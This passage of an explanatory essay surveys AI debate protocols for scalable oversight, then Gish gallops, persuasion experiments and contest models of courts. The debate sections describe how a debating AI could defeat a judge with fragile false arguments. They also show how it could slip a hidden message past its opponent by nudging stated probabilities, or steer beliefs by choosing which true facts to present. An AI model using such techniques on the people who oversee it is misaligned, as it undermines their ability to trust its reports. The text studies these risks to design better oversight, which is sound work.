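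The proof that an honest Ben can hold out against a dishonest Ana fixes her strategy and starts with a Ben who rates every combination of answers as equally likely. Whenever a test based on her strategy can tell his estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. A standard result about learning from small corrections limits the number of adjustments, so the finished Ben needs only a limited amount of computing beyond Ana's. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good enough Ben exists, but training would have to find him.

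This Ben may need much more than "comparable effort", because the bound on his size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the protocol is meant for a small, fixed number of subclaims.

The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so Ben may fail on a particular one. It uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other picks the best reply to it. Ben's winning strategy depends on Ana's. If training reaches such an equilibrium, and Ana has stable arguments made of subclaims she can answer, she will answer almost all questions correctly.

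The 2025 version of the main theorem wrongly defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

If Ana's argument is unstable, an honest Ben still wins on average when she is lying, but he may also win when she is right. Buhl and colleagues treat this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol gives no answer where it might have given a false one. They add that the protocol would be of little use if most questions people care about lacked stable arguments.

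### Ninety-nine papers

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of stable arguments. Under this protocol, Ben doesn't have to estimate anything. He either objects that Ana's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her subclaims at random, and the debate continues on that.

Their example is a claim that the judge should accept if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Ana says that 66 of them, or two thirds, are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. Ben can check one of the 66 at random, without any idea of which papers are bad, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a false one, which is slightly more than 1/4. Eleven independent picks would give him a chance of over 95 percent.

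If Ana says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, one false statement is enough to give her a majority. A random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Ben would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the protocol, he can instead show that the majority depends on a single paper, and Ana then loses immediately.

Fractional block sensitivity extends this reasoning to other ways of combining evidence. Ben gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Consider every set of subclaims that would reverse Ana's conclusion if she were wrong about exactly those. The weights in each such set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

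ρ = the minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

Ben then picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Ana's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has misjudged must form one of those sets, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Ben picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

If Ana claims that s of the 99 papers support her, ρ is s/(s − 49). It is about 2 if she claims all 99 papers, 3.9 if she claims 66, 9.2 if she claims 55 and 50 if she claims 50. If an argument needs all 99 subclaims to be true, ρ is 99. This is the same ρ as in the corrected definition of stability.

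Debate saves more work when arguments have several levels. Whether a paper is correct might depend on 99 further claims, each of those on 99 more, and so on for three levels. A full check would cover 99³, or 970,299, final claims. If ρ is at most 4 at every level, Ben's chance of following a lie to the final level is at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Running the debate 191 times would give him a 95 percent chance of catching Ana at least once. One catch is enough, because an honest Ana who can answer all her subclaims never loses.

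The judge makes at most 191 checks in this example, but Ana must answer 297 subclaims in each run, or about 57,000 in total. She must also be able to answer them correctly without expanding each one, or she may lose even when her claim is true. Ben's calculation is easy for a majority vote, where every paper that Ana counts gets the same weight, but a more complicated rule could leave him with a huge number of sets to consider.

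Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on an argument of this kind. If ρ is at least 4 at each of three levels, being right 95 percent of the time takes at least 58 checks (0.9 × 4³, rounded up). This holds even if Ben sees the full tree of claims and talks to Ana as much as he likes. The proof finds a set of final claims that Ben and the judge are unlikely to examine. Changing people's judgments on those claims alone would reverse the conclusion, and Ben and the judge would probably never notice.

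These 58 checks include Ben's as well as the judge's, so doubly-efficient debate is no exception. The judge checks one step, but only after Ben has gone through them all. For a three-level argument in which all 99 subclaims have to be true at every level, the minimum is about 873,000 checks. A false argument can therefore take little work to make and too much to refute, and better rules for choosing where to look won't change that. A forum can refuse to accept fragile arguments, but it will then turn away some true ones.

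There are two ways around this limit. Ana may find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, since the bound applies to a particular argument, not to the claim. Or somebody may find a way to drop the proof's assumption that debaters can ask what people would decide but can't inspect how they decide it. Mathematics has methods that exploit the inner workings of a calculation, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could adapt them to human judgment. For mathematical claims, which often do depend on every step, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring a proof that a computer can check and using debate for other claims.

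### When the opponent is stronger

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two AI systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Prover-estimator debate does assume equal ability, but the other two protocols don't need to.

| Protocol | Claims covered | Honest side's cost | How much stronger the opponent may be | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
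| Doubly-efficient debate | Those with a complete written argument that people can check | About T log T for T steps, and more if judgments vary | Any amount | Honesty wins whatever the opponent does |
| Prover-estimator debate | Those with a stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer | For the prover, answering the subclaims; for the estimator, somewhat more computing than the prover uses | Any amount if the prover is honest; an honest estimator needs more power than the prover | Stackelberg, on average over questions |
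| Fractional block sensitivity | The same as prover-estimator debate | For Ana, answering every subclaim; for Ben, about ρᵈ runs at d levels | Any amount | Dominant strategy, on each question |

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Ana is safe from an estimator of any size, but an honest Ben isn't safe from a much stronger Ana. This is because the theorem assumes that he has more computing power than she does and can consult her strategy while he forms his estimates. One of the protocol's authors has confirmed that it assumes debaters with similar heuristics and similar computing power. He thinks a stronger or very different Ana could make arguments that Ben couldn't defend against.

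In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Ben avoids this problem because he never has to judge whether Ana's subclaims are true. He needs to understand how they fit together, pick among them at random, and repeat the process enough times. The work needed to refute a false claim therefore depends on how fragile the argument is and how many levels it has, and Ana can't increase it by being cleverer. This doesn't fit the definition of bounded defensibility, which assumes that only the ratio of the two sides' power matters.

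The honest side needs some minimum strength even when the theorems allow its opponent unlimited resources. If Ana is right but can't find a stable argument, or lacks the resources to write out a complete one, she may lose. The theorems also assume that an honest debater can predict what people would decide, and that the judge gets the last question right. A more powerful opponent may know more about the mistakes the judge tends to make. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open how to cope with a judge who answers some questions wrongly.

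Chen and colleagues' method doesn't need Ben. Suppose Ana's conclusion would stand even if up to 5 percent of the human judgments behind it were reversed. The judge can then check a random selection of them, on the order of 20 in the version that needs the fewest, along with Ana's proof that she asked the right questions. Some versions work even if Ana has unlimited computing power, though they require more checks. But the whole procedure has to be fixed before she starts, whereas Li and colleagues let her break up her argument as she goes. Spot checks also fail when the conclusion depends on every answer.

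### Steering the judge with true statements

All these guarantees concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with a true claim and still use the debate for another purpose. In its example, Ana correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, and she can prove it in several ways. She picks the evidence that also hints that somebody neglected the bridge's maintenance. Nobody asked her to show that, and her opponent, Ben, has no reason to dispute it.

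They analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol for uncertain judgments, where Ana states a probability at each step. The protocol has to allow small errors, because honest debaters estimate these probabilities from samples. Ana can therefore nudge all her probabilities up if the hidden message is "neglect" and down if it isn't. If each nudge, Δ, is small enough, an honest Ben won't object, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the message is clear.

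With K = 1, the theorem allows nudges of up to about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Ana would need millions of steps to get the message through clearly, so this channel matters mainly in very long debates. Holland and colleagues also measure only how much information reaches the judge. They didn't test whether people would notice the message or change their minds because of it.

Choosing among facts can be much quicker. Holland and colleagues give the example of searching a list for any one of several correct answers. Similarly, suppose Ana has to prove that the accounts contain an error, and both the parks and the roads departments have made many. Any one of them proves her point. If she always shows one from parks, everything she says is true and the verdict is right, but the councillors may come to think poorly of the parks department.

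Holland and colleagues offer a partial remedy by letting Ben object to a pattern as well as to a single figure. If Ana's probabilities have leaned the same way over the last 100 steps, he can challenge their average, which reveals a lean ten times smaller than checking one step would. The judge then has to examine all 100 steps. This makes steady nudging harder, but it wouldn't stop Ana from choosing the parks department's errors, because all of her statements are completely accurate.

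## Does the faster arguer win when time is short?

The obfuscated arguments in the physics debates worked because nobody could find the flaw. A speaker can also get away with easily refuted claims by making more of them than an opponent has time to answer.

This tactic is best known as the "Gish Gallop". Eugenie Scott, an anthropologist who led the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, gave it that name in *Debates and the Globetrotters* (Scott, 1994). She named it after Duane Gish, a biochemist who debated scientists on behalf of the Institute for Creation Research. In most of these debates, the creationist could speak for 45 minutes or an hour, and the scientist could not hope to answer it all. In a later definition, quoted by NCSE (2023), Scott described the information as "accurate or not", so the term also covers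 true claims.

One of Scott's examples is the statement that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous evolutionary scientist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. This takes a few seconds to say, but the scientist debating then has to explain that Gould was talking about how fast evolution happens, that he never concluded it doesn't happen, and that a scientist's fame doesn't make a claim right. Even if the scientist answers several such points, listeners go home wondering about the one that wasn't answered.

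Scott's evidence comes from years of watching these debates, and Gish had advantages besides speed. The audience was mostly on his side, and some of it arrived in church buses. He was also well practised. *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994) describes his March 1994 debate against the astronomer Carlson Chambliss, by which time he had done far more than 300 debates. It is therefore hard to tell how much of his success came from the number of his claims. Scott did find that she coped better on radio and television, where she could interrupt after a claim and ask what followed from it.

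She also proposed a slower format, with ten minutes on a single topic, five minutes for a rebuttal and two for a reply. The sides would then swap roles. According to Scott, the institute refused to debate whenever somebody offered this format, and she took the refusals as a sign that it would work.

### Twenty claims in ten minutes

Suppose Ana makes 20 false claims to the council in ten minutes. Ben also has ten minutes, but he needs two minutes to refute each claim, so he refutes five and the other 15 go unanswered. Giving both of them an hour wouldn't help him, because Ana would make 120 claims and he would answer 30. If a refutation takes four times as long as a claim, Ben needs four times as much speaking time as Ana to answer everything.

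Who wins depends on what the chair does with the 15 claims that nobody examined. If the chair treats unanswered claims as conceded, Ana wins easily. She would still win if Ben could refute each claim in one minute, since ten claims would remain unanswered.

If unanswered claims count as unproven, Ana gets no credit for the 15 Ben didn't answer. She spent 30 seconds on each and proved none, so if she has to make the case, she loses even if Ben says nothing. But 20 true claims would also fail if she stated them as briefly. An honest speaker can adapt by making two or three claims and proving them. The rule protects Ben less well when he has to prove something and Ana only raises objections. If he has to answer every objection before the council will approve his plan, she can stop him with 20 bad ones.

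The chair could also draw five of the 20 claims at random and have Ben answer only those. If all five fail, the chair also learns something about the 15 that Ben never reached. If each of Ana's claims had an independent 50 percent chance of being true, five random ones would all fail only about 1 time in 32. (If exactly ten of the 20 were true, it would be about 1 time in 62.) A chair who initially thought it equally likely that all the claims were false or that each had an independent 50 percent chance of being true should now be about 97 percent sure that all 20 are false.

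The draw has to be random. If Ben picks the five claims, he will pick ones he knows to be false, and he can do that whether Ana has 20 false claims or only 10. The chair would see five refutations either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The journalist Mehdi Hasan advises people who face a gallop to choose the most ridiculous claim, stay on it until it has clearly failed, and then tell the audience what the galloper is doing. This may well win over an audience, but a judge should learn little from seeing the weakest claim fail, because a mostly honest speaker has a weakest claim too. The judge would learn more by making Ana nominate her strongest claim, because if that one fails, the others are probably no better.

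Random sampling can miss a decisive claim. If 19 of Ana's 20 claims are rubbish and the other is true and decisive, a random draw of five will miss it 75 percent of the time.

### Two out of a hundred

One contributor to an online forum held that nobody should reject a theory with many separate arguments behind it after refuting only two bad ones. Another objected that this invites Gish gallops, because a reader given a list of 100 arguments against evolution could never say that its author had poor reasons without working through all 100.

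A third contributor answered that two terrible arguments are enough to show that the author can't tell good arguments from bad, and that the reader may reasonably stop reading. The first contributor agreed, but pointed out that this is a conclusion about the author. To conclude that evolution is true, the reader needs a good argument for it, and bad arguments against it don't supply one.

That seems right, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the first two arguments fail and each of the other 98 independently has a 1 percent chance of being good, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one of them is good. But the chances aren't independent, because a true theory has no correct refutation. Somebody with strong evidence for evolution can therefore infer that no argument on the list refutes it. The reader's confidence that the 98 unread arguments fail has to come mostly from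 that evidence. The two failures add to that confidence only by showing that the author is careless.

Another contributor worried that once people know a reader stops after two bad arguments, they would submit only the two respectable arguments everybody has heard and keep back new ideas that are probably wrong. The reader might then see the same two arguments a thousand times and miss ten new ones that were correct. One reply was that a reader could use the two-argument test only on people who submit long lists. This limits the damage, though it still discourages somebody with 20 honest but speculative ideas from sending them all at once.

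### Is refuting a claim really ten times the work?

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. This adage is now known as Brandolini's law, but he did not measure the difference. The economist Frédéric Bastiat made a similar complaint in 1845, writing that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete.

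If the law held exactly in the council chamber, Ben would need five minutes to refute each of Ana's 30-second claims, and he would have time for two of the 20. Real cases vary widely. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days checking a video about COVID-19 that he said had taken a pineapple importer 15 minutes to make. Counting eight-hour days, checking the video took 96 times as long as making it. But journalists remember extreme cases, and the 15 minutes presumably leave out the time the importer spent collecting the claims. By contrast, anybody who held the receipt for payment 307 could refute Ana's £12,000 figure in less time than she took to state it.

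The ratio also depends on what people count. Yates had to find experts, interview them and write something readable, but he had to do this only once for everybody who had seen the video. The effort per use falls each time somebody repeats the same false claim, because the same refutation still applies. New claims need new refutations, which is one reason for concern about language models, since people can use them to produce new claims with almost no effort.

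Asking a question can take even less effort than making a claim. "Sealioning" means pursuing somebody with endless polite requests for evidence while pretending not to know the answers. The word comes from a 2014 webcomic by David Malki in which a sea lion overhears a rude remark about sea lions and follows the speaker home, asking her to justify it. The questioner has no position to defend and only has to outlast the other person, so this tactic relies on endurance more than speed. In Rescher's terms, the questioner is an opponent who repeats "for all you have shown" and never accepts that anything has been shown.

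A sincere beginner may ask the same questions. In a survey of members of an online forum associated with the Gamergate harassment campaign, some complained that their opponents used the word "sealioning" to dismiss legitimate requests for proof. The questioner's reaction to a good answer is better evidence of sincerity than the question, since someone who wants to know will usually stop asking. Malki later said he was targeting the idea that any patient stranger can claim as much of a person's attention as they like, an objection that applies to sincere strangers too.

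### Competitive debate at full speed

American policy debate comes close to applying the rule that an unanswered argument is conceded. Two teams of two argue about a proposed government policy, and a judge can easily justify voting against a team that leaves an argument unanswered. Debaters responded by talking extremely fast, which they call "spreading", from "speed" and "reading". Spreading dominated the US school circuit in the 1990s.

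The order of speeches adds to the time pressure at one point. In the usual high school format, the team opposing the policy gives an eight-minute speech and a five-minute speech in a row, and the other team then has five minutes to answer. If the 13 minutes contain 20 arguments, the speaker replying has 15 seconds for each. If the opposing team doubles its speed and fits in 40, the speaker has seven and a half seconds for each and must talk twice as fast to say as much about each one. Each team gets 26 minutes overall, and the team in favour of the policy speaks first and last.

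The first team to argue faster gains an advantage, and then every team needs to do the same. When both teams double their speed, the balance between them hardly changes, but the judge has to follow twice as many arguments in the same time.

Critics have called spreading exclusionary, partly because teams with more money can buy ready-made material that helps them fit in more arguments. But it is hard to tell how much of a well-funded team's success is due to speed, because a large programme can also pay for more coaches, research and practice. A better test would have the same teams debate at different speeds, before judges who apply different rules about unanswered arguments. Even then, we would learn little about whether false claims beat true ones, because most policy resolutions don't have a known right answer.

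### Do more arguments persuade more people?

Ordinary listeners may assume that a position with many arguments is strong, though they don't keep a tally of conceded points. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) offers a possible explanation: people may learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the good arguments they encounter tend to be long and detailed.

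In 1984, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether more arguments are more persuasive. They gave people messages with either three or nine arguments, and varied how good the arguments were and how much the issue mattered to the reader. Readers with little at stake agreed more when there were nine arguments. For readers with a lot at stake, the effect of adding arguments depended on how good they were. So a Gish gallop should work best on people who don't much care about the subject.

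Similar experiments have had mixed results. In one reported in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), people read two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable speaker. Six arguments changed more minds than two among people who expected to discuss the topic afterwards. The number made no difference to the others, who went by whether they liked the speaker. Petty and Cacioppo later found the reverse pattern. Perhaps two and six are too close together for an uninvolved reader to notice the difference, but that is a guess.

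In a later experiment, researchers again compared three arguments with nine, and tried harder to make the issue matter to students by letting them vote on the questions in their own final examination. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports that the number of arguments had no significant effect overall. The arguments turned out to be of middling quality, which could explain why adding more neither helped nor hurt with attentive readers, but doesn't explain the lack of an effect on the rest.

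Weak arguments may even make an attentive audience less convinced. In an experiment using messages about compulsory examinations for final-year students, researchers varied the numbers of strong and weak arguments separately and found that adding weak arguments to strong ones could make a message less persuasive. If so, a galloper would do better with a careful audience by making fewer arguments.

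However, an argument can count as "strong" in this research without being sound. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) discusses a test in which Areni and Lutz asked people to rate Petty and Cacioppo's arguments. The strong arguments promised more desirable consequences than the weak ones, but people did not rate those consequences as more likely to follow. The attentive readers in the 1984 study may therefore have been responding to how attractive the promised results were. This gives little reassurance that attentive readers would resist a gallop of false but appealing claims. The readers in these experiments also did not hear an opponent who was running out of time.

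### Answering the method instead of each claim

Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, psychologists at the University of Erfurt, added an opponent in six online experiments published in 2019. The 1,773 participants, from Germany and the United States, read or heard somebody argue against an established scientific position. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change. For the vaccination experiments, they invented a disease, "dysomeria", so that nobody would already have an opinion about it.

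One group of participants heard no reply. The other three heard an advocate for science use a topic rebuttal, which gives the facts, a technique rebuttal, which explains the trick in the argument, or both. If the speaker demands a vaccine that is 100 percent safe, a topic rebuttal describes the vaccine's safety record, while a technique rebuttal explains that the demand is impossible to meet because no medical product, not even aspirin, is completely safe.

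Schmid and Betsch measured people's attitudes and intentions before and after, and reported differences in standard deviations. Technique rebuttal reduced the damage by 0.31 for both attitudes and intentions. Topic rebuttal reduced it by 0.21 for attitudes and 0.33 for intentions. Combining the two had no clear advantage over using one. An effect of 0.31 is modest, meaning that the average person who heard the rebuttal ended up better off than about 62 percent of those who didn't.

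The technique rebuttal might save time. Schmid and Betsch sort arguments against vaccination into five topics and five techniques, and they advise speakers to prepare only the five topics or the five techniques instead of all 25 combinations. If Ana's 20 false claims use only five techniques, and Ben can explain each technique in two minutes, he can cover them all in his ten minutes.

The experiments didn't test this. The advocate had time to answer what the other speaker had said, and nobody faced 20 claims at once. Listeners would also have to recognise a technique in the claims Ben didn't mention. Identifying the technique removes Ana's support for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

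Staying away had the worst results. An unanswered speaker did about half a standard deviation more damage than one who faced an advocate (0.49 for attitudes and 0.57 for intentions). Scott's advice to turn such debates down mostly concerns a different situation. In the experiments, the audience heard the speaker whether or not anybody replied, whereas Scott thought that scientists who accepted helped to draw the crowd and rouse the other side's supporters. Schmid and Betsch agree that refusing is better if it would get the debate cancelled. In five of their six experiments, the audience usually came away less favourable to the scientific position than before, even when an advocate took part.

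They took their measurements immediately afterwards and asked about intentions, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit lasts or changes what people do. Later experiments reproduced the main result. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people mock television discussions in three laboratory experiments. In the first, with 101 psychology students, a rebuttal again protected attitudes, but its effect on intentions was marginally significant.

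They also tested whether numbers help the honest side by showing some viewers three advocates for science and three opponents, and others five advocates and one opponent. They found no evidence that the larger team reduced the damage, even in the experiment where all the guests spoke. A warning before the programme did help, whether or not anybody rebutted the opponent. It explained that giving two sides equal time can mislead viewers when nearly all the evidence is on one side.

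*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four more experiments, with 3,226 American adults, using written social media discussions about vaccines and genetically modified food. Rebuttals worked even when the advocate was rude, and silence again did harm. Schmid worked on all of these studies, so they are less independent than studies by separate teams would be.

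Research on corrections more generally is less encouraging. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín combined 245 results from 75 studies of corrections to misinformation about science. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026), Chan and Albarracín answered that they had never suggested corrections have no effect, and described the effect as significant but small. The two sides now disagree mainly about its size.

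Time pressure probably makes corrections less effective than they are in a typical study. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. A speaker who has to answer 20 claims in a short time can't do that. The order of speeches may also matter. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* cites research in which explaining a misleading technique worked equally well before or after the misinformation, while giving the facts didn't work if the misinformation came afterwards. If this holds in live debates, Ben should use his time to explain Ana's techniques whenever she speaks last.

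### One argument that uses up the whole budget

Software agents can run out of time in a dispute, even though they don't get bored or favor likeable speakers. Denzinger's *Malicious Argumentation* describes how one agent can exploit this when arguing with others. To attack a claim, an agent puts forward a set of statements that together contradict it. The others have to check that the statements really do contradict the claim and that they don't contradict one another. The second check is needed because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent could refute any claim if the others missed a contradiction among its statements.

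Since these checks may never finish, each agent stops after a while and follows a default rule. Suppose Ana's program attacks a true claim with 300 statements that have a contradiction buried in them. Ben's program would need an hour to find the contradiction but allows only ten seconds per check. If it accepts by default, the bogus attack succeeds. Rejecting by default stops the attack, but also blocks any honest argument that takes longer than ten seconds to check, such as one based on Ana's 400 pages of load calculations. Denzinger warns that an agent that keeps rejecting valid arguments becomes more and more isolated.

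Ana's program doesn't have to be fast to do this, and a single argument may be enough. Kuipers and Denzinger described tactics of this kind in 2010. In 2017 they extended them to a strategy for a whole dispute, "Exhaust and Protract", in which the agent tries to use up the others' resources and drag out the process. If Ben's program has one budget for the entire dispute, the default rule decides every argument that comes after the budget runs out, including those the program could have checked in a second. Kuipers and Denzinger showed in a worked example that the strategy can change the decision, but not how often it would.

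### When more debate makes things worse

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, García and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which a longer debate helps the correct side only if the debaters never accept a bad argument.

In the model, two debaters hold opinions on a few propositions. Three propositions give eight possible positions, one of which is the truth. An argument such as "p, therefore q" rules out every position in which p is true and q is false. A debater who holds one of those positions must move to one that is still open, changing as few opinions as possible. An argument counts as valid in the model if it doesn't rule out the true position, so a long series of valid arguments tends to bring the debaters closer to the truth.

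This can go wrong even when two of the three arguments someone hears are valid. Suppose Ben believes, correctly, that engineers strengthened the old bridge, that the new certificate is genuine, and that the bridge can carry the bus. He then accepts a bad argument that the bridge must be weak because engineers strengthened it, and so can't carry the bus. This conflicts with his three beliefs, so he gives up the third. Next he hears a valid argument that if the certificate is genuine, the bridge can carry the bus. Since he no longer thinks it can, the smallest change he can make is to decide that the certificate is fake. A second valid argument, that a strengthened bridge can carry the bus, then leads him to deny that engineers strengthened it. He is now wrong about all three.

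Handfield and colleagues vary the probability that debaters accept an invalid argument. When it is zero, the debaters do best at finding the truth if both keep arguing from what they believe to conclusions they don't yet accept, whatever the debate's length. When it is above zero, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates, because they can lead to a stalemate before either debater does more damage.

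A gallop gives a listener many chances to make a mistake. If Ben has a 5 percent chance of accepting each of Ana's 20 false claims, and the chances are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that he accepts at least one.

The harm is probably smaller in real debates than in the model, where a position can never return once an argument has ruled it out. A real person who found himself calling a certificate fake might go back and look for his mistake. Handfield and colleagues chose this rule to keep the logic simple. The debaters in the model also take turns at random, so neither has a speed advantage.

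The debaters in the model want true beliefs but also dislike changing their minds. When errors are common, refusing to debate is their best choice under a wide range of conditions, because an argument is too likely to change a debater's mind without leading to a true belief. If both refuse, they keep their initial opinions, which are right half the time on average.

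## Does the richer side win in courts, lobbying and science?

In a timed debate, both speakers get the same number of minutes. In most other disputes, the richer side can spend more on its argument, including on lawyers, expert witnesses and laboratory tests. Suppose the council postpones its vote on the bridge. Ana's bus company spends £40,000 arguing that the bus should be allowed to cross, and Ben's residents' group spends £10,000 arguing against it.

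Economists often describe such disputes with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort into a chance of winning. The best known comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, meaning spending money to win favours from a government. If Ana spends a and Ben spends b, then:

Ana's chance of winning = a / (a + b)

By this formula she has an 80 percent chance. As in the definition of bounded defensibility, only the ratio between the two sides matters. The formula takes no account of who is right, and it doesn't explain why money should sway a judge who wants the right answer.

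### From spending to belief

*Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) explains Tullock's formula with a model in which each side spends money to produce evidence. The judge treats the ratio between the two amounts of evidence as a likelihood ratio and, following Bayes' rule, multiplies the initial odds by it. If the judge starts at even odds and evidence grows in proportion to spending, the judge's final probability that Ana is right is exactly Tullock's a / (a + b).

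This version has room for the truth. Skaperdas and Vaidya multiply Ana's evidence by φ and Ben's by 1 − φ, where φ is above 1/2 if she is right and below 1/2 if she is wrong. With evidence proportional to spending, the result is:

odds in Ana's favour = initial odds × β × [φa / ((1 − φ)b)]^μ

Here β measures the judge's bias in weighing Ana's evidence against Ben's, and μ measures how strongly the judge reacts to differences in evidence. Both equal 1 for an unbiased judge who uses the ratio unadjusted.

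Suppose Ben is right, and a pound spent on the true side yields four times as much evidence as a pound spent on the false side. Then φ is 0.2. With equal budgets, Ben would have an 80 percent chance of winning. Ana has outspent him by 4 to 1, which cancels his advantage and makes the odds even. She must spend more than four times as much as Ben to win more than half the time, so his position has a bounded defensibility of about 4. If Ana were right, her advantages in spending and evidence would multiply to 16 to 1, giving her a 94 percent chance.

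The formula raises money and truth to the same power, but one may affect the outcome more than the other. In *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001) found that whether lawsuits give each side what it deserves depends on how much legal effort affects the outcome compared with actual fault. If the odds rose only with the square root of the spending ratio, Ana's 4 to 1 spending advantage would count as 2 to 1, and Ben would win two times in three.

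A judge who is 80 percent sure of a claim usually just rules for it, rather than ruling against it one time in five. If the judge always picks the likelier claim and both sides know the judge's initial opinion, the side with the stronger evidence wins every time. Skaperdas and Vaidya recover the smooth formula by assuming that the parties don't know that opinion and consider every starting probability equally likely. The standard of proof then works as a handicap. If the judge must be 90 percent sure before ruling for Ana, she needs nine times as much evidence as Ben to have an even chance.

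They also consider disputes where each side looks for a single piece of evidence and may fail to find it. Each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' chances of finding their evidence. If Ben has a 90 percent chance of finding his document, Ana's chance of finding hers can be at most ten percentage points higher, however much she spends.

This result depends on the judge taking the evidence at face value. Skaperdas and Vaidya's judge sees neither the budgets nor how each side produced its evidence, and they acknowledge that this lets the bigger spender mislead the court. A judge who knew the budgets could do much better. In the example, equal amounts of evidence would prove that Ben is right, because if Ana were right, she would have 16 times as much evidence as he does.

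### Is the truth cheaper to support?

In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), the American judge and economist Richard Posner argues that the side with the stronger case can generally get favourable evidence at a lower cost, so competition between the parties should favour whoever deserves to win. In *Contested Persuasion*, Skaperdas and Vaidya expect this too, but they give asbestos claims as an exception, because people made ill by asbestos may find it very hard to prove what caused their illness. They suggest that the truth's advantage also depends on such things as how well the media filter out politicians' false statements.

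In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) reach a more optimistic conclusion about juries. In their model, the jury starts out prejudiced and doesn't realise that each side shows only the evidence that helps it. It still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

*Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) explains its model with a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, which both sides know and the jury doesn't. Each side pays £1 per toss. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, which cost £1.25 each on average, and the defendant shows only tails, which cost £5 each on average. The jury treats everything it sees as one random sample and awards the plaintiff £1,000 times its estimate of the share of heads.

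Suppose the jury starts out biased towards the defendant, as if it had already seen 10 heads and 30 tails. The plaintiff keeps showing heads until another one would raise the award by less than £1.25, and the defendant keeps showing tails until another one would lower it by less than £5. Both stop when the jury's total, including the imaginary tosses, is 128 heads and 32 tails. The jury's estimate is then 128/160, or 80 percent, which is correct. The plaintiff has shown 118 heads, but the defendant has shown only two tails because the jury started as if it had already seen 30.

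The result doesn't hold when the jury's prejudice is stronger. If the jury begins as if it had seen 50 tails, the defendant has no reason to produce any. The plaintiff then stops at a total of 150 heads, and the jury's estimate of 75 percent is too low.

Competition corrects the jury's initial prejudice here, but it doesn't correct for one side's cheaper evidence. If the defendant owns a laboratory and pays only 25p per toss, a tail costs £1.25, the same as a head. The parties stop at 200 heads and 200 tails, and the jury's estimate is 50 percent. This is the same standoff as when Ana outspent Ben by 4 to 1.

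Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino (2000) changed the model so that the jury's bias multiplies the evidence instead of adding imaginary tosses to it. If a jury counts each of the plaintiff's heads as a quarter of a head, it will discount any extra heads in the same way. Farmer and Pecorino found that competition between the parties does not remove this kind of bias either, and can make it worse.

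Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a judge can learn everything relevant from parties who may withhold facts but can't invent them. A well-informed and sceptical judge may need to hear only one side. For example, if the chair knows that Ana's company inspected the bridge but she doesn't produce the report, the chair can assume that it is unfavourable. A less sophisticated judge can rely on rivalry if the parties' interests are opposed enough, because Ben will want to show any fact that Ana wants to hide.

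This only works if Ben knows the fact. If he can't afford an inspection, and the chair doesn't know that Ana commissioned one, neither rivalry nor suspicion will reveal the fact. Milgrom and Roberts say that competition isn't generally enough when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed.

In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) consider opponents who choose which studies to commission and must show the judge the results. They find that when one side's gain is the other's loss, the judge typically learns the truth. Either side could commission a study that settles the question, so neither will accept a worse result than full disclosure would give it. Neither can get a better result, because the other would then get a worse one.

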